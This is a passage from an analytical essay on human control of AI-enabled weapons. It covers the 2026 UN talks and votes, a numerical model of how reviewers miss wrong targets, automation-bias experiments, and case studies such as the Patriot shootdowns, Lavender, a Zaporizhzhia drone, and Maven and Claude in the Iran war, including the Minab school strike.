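The elements also describe the weapons they apply to. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that what matters is a system's capabilities, not its intended purpose. A launcher with an automatic mode therefore seems to count even when a person approves each shot.

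The chair also suggested that the delegates "stop the clock", and they finished in the early hours of 5 September under the previous day's date. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the text's requirement for human control and judgement and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, but also lists what Russia, the United States and others had weakened or removed. The text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

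Those cuts remove much of Roff and Moyes's first element, predictable technology. A few days later, the chair presented the report at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and described a softer replacement, a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The text also contains measures on responsibility and accountability, but it offers less on timely human action. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control. A later post from the Lieber Institute likewise concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing law.

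Applied to the two attacks on the aid agency's truck, the three approaches give different results.

| Approach | The officer approves the classifier's label | A launcher that keeps learning attacks alone |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Covered if the classifier is part of the weapon; her judgement must be "appropriate" | Allowed if senior officials approve it and commanders can exercise appropriate judgement |
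| ICRC proposals | Not covered, though ordinary law applies | Banned if people cannot sufficiently predict its effects |
| UN elements | Probably not covered, because a person intervenes | Allowed if control and human judgement ensure that its use is lawful |

The ICRC and the UN group address only weapons that act without a person, not the more common arrangement in which software recommends and a person approves. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a system that only classifies contacts as friendly or hostile can still lead to an attack later. If meaningful human control matters because people must be able to judge and answer for what they do, there is no good reason to limit it to weapons with no human in the loop.

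### The vote and the review conference

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the convention's members to negotiate additional rules. AllAfrica (2026) reports 163 votes in favour, 9 abstentions and 5 votes against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* reports that a resolution in December 2024 won 166 votes, but that resolution only set up two days of informal consultations. The 2026 resolution asked for much more and won only three fewer votes.

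Votes of that kind do not bind the convention, whose 128 members decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years. The group is to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

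Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are accurate. The group's earlier mandate was to formulate elements "without prejudging" what they were for. It now has to elaborate an instrument, but any member can still prevent that instrument from becoming law.

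Supporters of a treaty argue that time is short. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warned that autonomous weapons could become entrenched in military practice before any rules exist. Austria feared that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. Panama argued that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when a weapon's use leads to a war crime. Stop Killer Robots had also linked human control to legal responsibility in its March *Statement on Box V* (2026), and added that users need a working understanding of the system.

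Opponents hold that existing law is enough. Russia told the conference's preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide on the form of human control. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States argues that the law already requires human judgement in distinguishing civilians, weighing harm and taking precautions. It adds that fixed standards would disadvantage armies whose enemies ignore them, and that commanders remain accountable in any case. China, whose position is less clear, supports further consensus-based talks, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes its commitment to human control as leaving "ample room for interpretation".

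Existing law applies, but that does not make it specific enough. The duty to take feasible precautions applied to the strike on the aid workers, but it did not specify that the procurement office had to pass on its trial results or how much time the commander had to allow. Rules on testing, information and limits of use would help fill these gaps. The worry about enemies who ignore the rules is better founded, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states most opposed to this one include major military powers.

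States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did with the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Anews mentions the General Assembly, where no single government has a veto, as a possible forum. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a researcher at SIPRI objects to treating a binding treaty and nothing at all as the only options.

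National purchasing rules are one option in between. In the allAfrica article, a researcher at the Institute for Security Studies in Nairobi proposes that governments require suppliers to disclose how a system selects targets and how it performed in tests, and that governments reassess the system after every software change. A state could adopt such a rule on its own. The rule would have helped the officer only if it had also required the army's procurement office to tell her what it had learned.

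## Human oversight in use: time, information and the habit of agreeing

The officer who approved the strike on the aid agency's truck had two minutes and had never seen the trial results. With an hour and the results in front of her, she might still have approved it, out of habit or because refusing targets had damaged other officers' careers. Her approval can change what happens only if five conditions hold:

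1. She has time to examine the proposal.
2. She has relevant information that does not come from the machine.
3. She is competent to judge that information.
4. She has the authority to refuse.
5. Nobody will penalise her for refusing.

These conditions concern the reviewer, whereas tracking and tracing concern the whole system around her. An army can grant her authority in one line of a manual, but the other conditions depend on staffing, training and how superiors behave, so an army can lose them without changing any rule.

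### What review achieves in a thousand cases

Suppose 10 per cent of the targets a system proposes are wrong, and a reviewer stops 20 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, she stops 20 of the 100 wrong targets and 45 of the 900 right ones. She approves the other 935, of which 80 are wrong. Her review reduces the error rate only from 10 per cent of proposals to 8.6 per cent of approvals.

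More generally, if $e$ is the share of proposals that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong targets she stops and $r$ the share of right targets she stops, then the share of her approvals that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s)+(1-e)(1-r)}.$$

If $s$ and $r$ are equal, this equals $e$, however often she refuses. A reviewer who can't tell wrong targets from right ones prevents some wrongful attacks only by preventing attacks in general.

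To see which change would help most, we need to know why she misses 80 wrong targets. Suppose the losses happen like this:

| Stage | Wrong targets she could still stop |
|---|---|
| The system proposes them | 100 |
| She can get independent evidence of the mistake | 80 |
| She has time to look at it | 40 |
| She recognises what it means | 32 |
| She has the authority to refuse | 32 |
| She refuses despite the risk to her career | 20 |

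The army could then improve one thing at a time, leaving the other proportions as they are.

| Change | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8.6% |
| She stops no right targets | 80 | 8.2% |
| Evidence is available for every mistake | 75 | 8.1% |
| She recognises every mistake she has time to check | 75 | 8.1% |
| Refusing carries no risk | 68 | 7.4% |
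| She always has enough time | 60 | 6.6% |
| The system proposes half as many wrong targets | 40 | 4.2% |

Of the five conditions, time helps most here because it is the scarcest. If she had an hour for each target but only the system's own video to look at, more time would help very little, and she would need other information.

Halving the system's errors helps more than any single improvement to the review. A more accurate system may make the reviewer less attentive, but even if she then caught only 10 per cent of the wrong targets, 4.7 per cent of her approvals would be wrong. The gain can still disappear if the army uses the better system to attack more often.

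The reviewer's refusals also give a misleading picture of her work. Of her 65 refusals, 45 were mistakes. A commander who looked only at her refusals would conclude that she was too cautious and might penalise her for it, although her bigger failing is the 80 wrong targets she let through.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Researchers have studied two errors a reviewer can make. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine when other evidence shows it is mistaken, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it.

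Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

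People's experience with AI, such as programming or using AI applications, affected how readily they followed it. Those with the least experience had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with moderate experience and fell to 18 per cent for those with the most. The pattern was stronger for familiarity (having heard or read about AI), at 19, 29 and 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Because the advice could be right, these figures show how willing people were to follow AI, and only indirectly how often they were wrong to do so.

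Evidence from military personnel is scarcer. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment, conducted in 2022. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The trials counted include those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

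This is encouraging, but the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right during practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, little better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though they say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused it. The cadets were also not yet officers, and they were not tested in combat.

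The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust. But advisers with positive descriptions were right no more often than the others, so relying on the description did not help the cadets find the right answer. An army whose officers respond this way has to make sure its descriptions of a system are accurate.

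By the study's count, cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because the study counts people as rejecting advice whenever they keep their first answer. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so those trials seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer.

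Other evidence also gives reason to take algorithm aversion seriously. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better member, as one would expect if people often overrule correct answers. Kahn and colleagues give the military example of the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 people. They say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Navy's inquiry found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. Telling reviewers to distrust machines would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

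### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated decision aid triggered them, and the army's practice of favouring automated settings made them more likely.

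The British inquiry found that the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and received no reply to the signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had poor access to the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

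The crew had the authority to hold fire, but very little time and almost no independent information. They were competent to operate the system but less able to question it. There is no public evidence that the army would have punished them for waiting, but they had another reason to fire, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar.

### Lavender

The public record on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, is more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these accounts, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was male, although the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Officers also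 said they had to treat its output much like an order.

The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to Outlook India's summary of the army's position, human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and refer to a later investigation by The Washington Post. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to require in a target.

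That explanation would clear the reviewers of automation bias, but it would not make the targeting more accurate. If commanders accept that one target in ten is wrong, a reviewer who applies that standard perfectly will approve many of the errors.

The officers say reviewers lacked time and independent information, and had little real authority to refuse. The army says reviewers had independent information and authority, and presumably they also had enough time to use them if that is right. Neither account shows how competent the reviewers were or what happened to those who refused. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long reviews took, what reviewers consulted and how often they refused.

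### Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. The deaths are well established, but it is less certain what role the drone's software played.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, says that operators had directed the drone to this station. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that software then selected the object to hit, probably propane tanks. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed this.

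The physical evidence is suggestive. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, journalists saw small Nvidia computers inside two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but they could have been following a programmed route. Ukrainian specialists read the code and terrain images on an unencrypted module and concluded that Russian developers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that, if confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

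If the Ukrainian account is right, nobody reviewed the choice of object, so that choice met none of the five conditions. However, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses a label that obscures what people did. People chose to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and nothing suggests that they lacked the time or authority to choose differently. The software may have worked as its developers intended. Hitting the propane tanks as planned could have killed even more people, so a human reviewer with the same aim would not have made the attack safe.

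### Claude, Maven and the war against Iran

The fourth case concerns software that proposes targets and leaves approval to people. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) appeared two days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In it, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the US defence department, now called the Department of War, already used the company's language model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He ruled out its use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the weapons cannot exercise the judgement of trained troops.

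A system that recommends targets for a person to approve falls outside both exclusions. The statement therefore leaves the department to decide how much time and information that person needs.

The department has said publicly that people make the decisions. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, as saying "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but he named no system. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for the command, told Manson in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that AI screened data first so that analysts could concentrate on verification, and that it did not make targeting decisions. Neither man said how long an officer had to review a target.

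Unnamed people familiar with the operations told Manson that the command used the Maven Smart System, a planning platform made by Palantir, and that Claude was one of the language models running on it. Anthropic declined to comment. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays press reports that the platform suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and gave their coordinates. The platform also reportedly recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. A reviewer who relies on that assessment has no independent information on whether the strike has legal grounds, which is one of the main questions she has to answer.

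American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked at once and had prepared targets beforehand. One of those strikes shows what can go wrong when people are in the loop.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, though other counts differ. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the explanation of how it happened comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

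They said that the site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The mistake resembles the one with the aid agency's truck, where the procurement office had the information the officer needed.

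Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff using Maven could often prepare a target list in minutes instead of hours. Some personnel expected the software to flag outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

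The officials describe a wrong entry in a database that people had created years earlier, and a hurried review that relied on software to catch the error. None of this establishes that AI chose the school or that Claude had any part in the strike. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* quotes Cooper's assurance, from a Pentagon briefing, that "humans are always in the loop", and that may be true of this strike too. Punishing only the person who approved the strike could make her a moral crumple zone.

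The table applies the five conditions to the cases. For Zaporizhzhia, it covers only the choice of object.

| Condition | Patriot (Tornado) | Lavender, officers' account | Lavender, army's account | Zaporizhzhia | Minab, officials' account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No, about a minute | No | Implied | No reviewer | Probably not |
| Independent information | Almost none | No | Yes | No reviewer | It existed but did not reach the reviewers |
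| Competence | Partly | Unknown | Implied | No reviewer | Doubtful, since some misunderstood the software |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No reviewer | Yes, by official statements |
| No penalty for refusing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No reviewer | Unknown |

For the Iran campaign as a whole, the official statements support only one of the five conditions, authority. The last row is almost empty because armies rarely publish what happens to people who refuse. To find out, an inquiry would have to compare the later careers of officers who often refused targets with those of officers who rarely did.

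### Speed and what to do about review

The military case for speed is strong in some situations. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away before a long review ends, and soldiers under attack cannot wait an hour for help. In GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*, Cooper says AI let his forces engage targets at "the speed of thought". Software also saves labour. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

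HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury* quotes the head of US Air Force special operations on how AI tools passed top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to the crews of Reaper drones, work that would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes. Faster delivery gives crews more information to base a decision on, whereas a shorter deadline for approval leaves them less time to use it.

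Slower procedures make most sense for fixed targets. The school in Minab had been in the same place for years. If software cuts the preparation of a target from four hours to ten minutes, the army can add a half-hour check and still finish in a sixth of the original time. Even if a surprise attack has to hit many fixed sites at once so that the enemy can't move people and equipment out of them, staff can check the sites before the attack begins, unless their leaders order the attack at short notice. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets.

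Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. They then can't simply agree with the machine, and every disagreement leaves a record that someone else can examine. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiments do not show how much it helps. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that designs work best against automation bias when they make people verify the output independently. In Minab, a reviewer who had studied a recent image without knowing the site's label might have noticed the playground, but judging first would not have helped her if she had seen only the old database entry.

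A short training course on AI could make officers more inclined to follow it, if Horowitz and Kahn's curve describes how individuals change as they learn and not just how people differ. Wood's proposal for handlers, who learn how their own system fails, is a better model for training. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. But that knowledge is of little use without time to apply it, and the Patriot crew had only one minute.

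Audits that cover more than refusals can show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Exercises with planted wrong targets would test these reviewers as well as C-RAM operators, and the army could investigate a random sample of real strikes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. He added that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

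Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the matter, it has already found some. The function is useful, but it will not catch an error if the contrary evidence is in a database Maven cannot read. It may also encourage people to assume that the software will catch what they miss, an assumption that reportedly contributed to the strike in Minab. An army that adopts the function should keep measuring how many errors its reviewers find without it.

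How much speed an army should give up for better review depends on what the speed achieves. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. American forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the fighting was still going on in late November. A slower review would probably have done the United States very little harm, at least for the fixed sites on that list.
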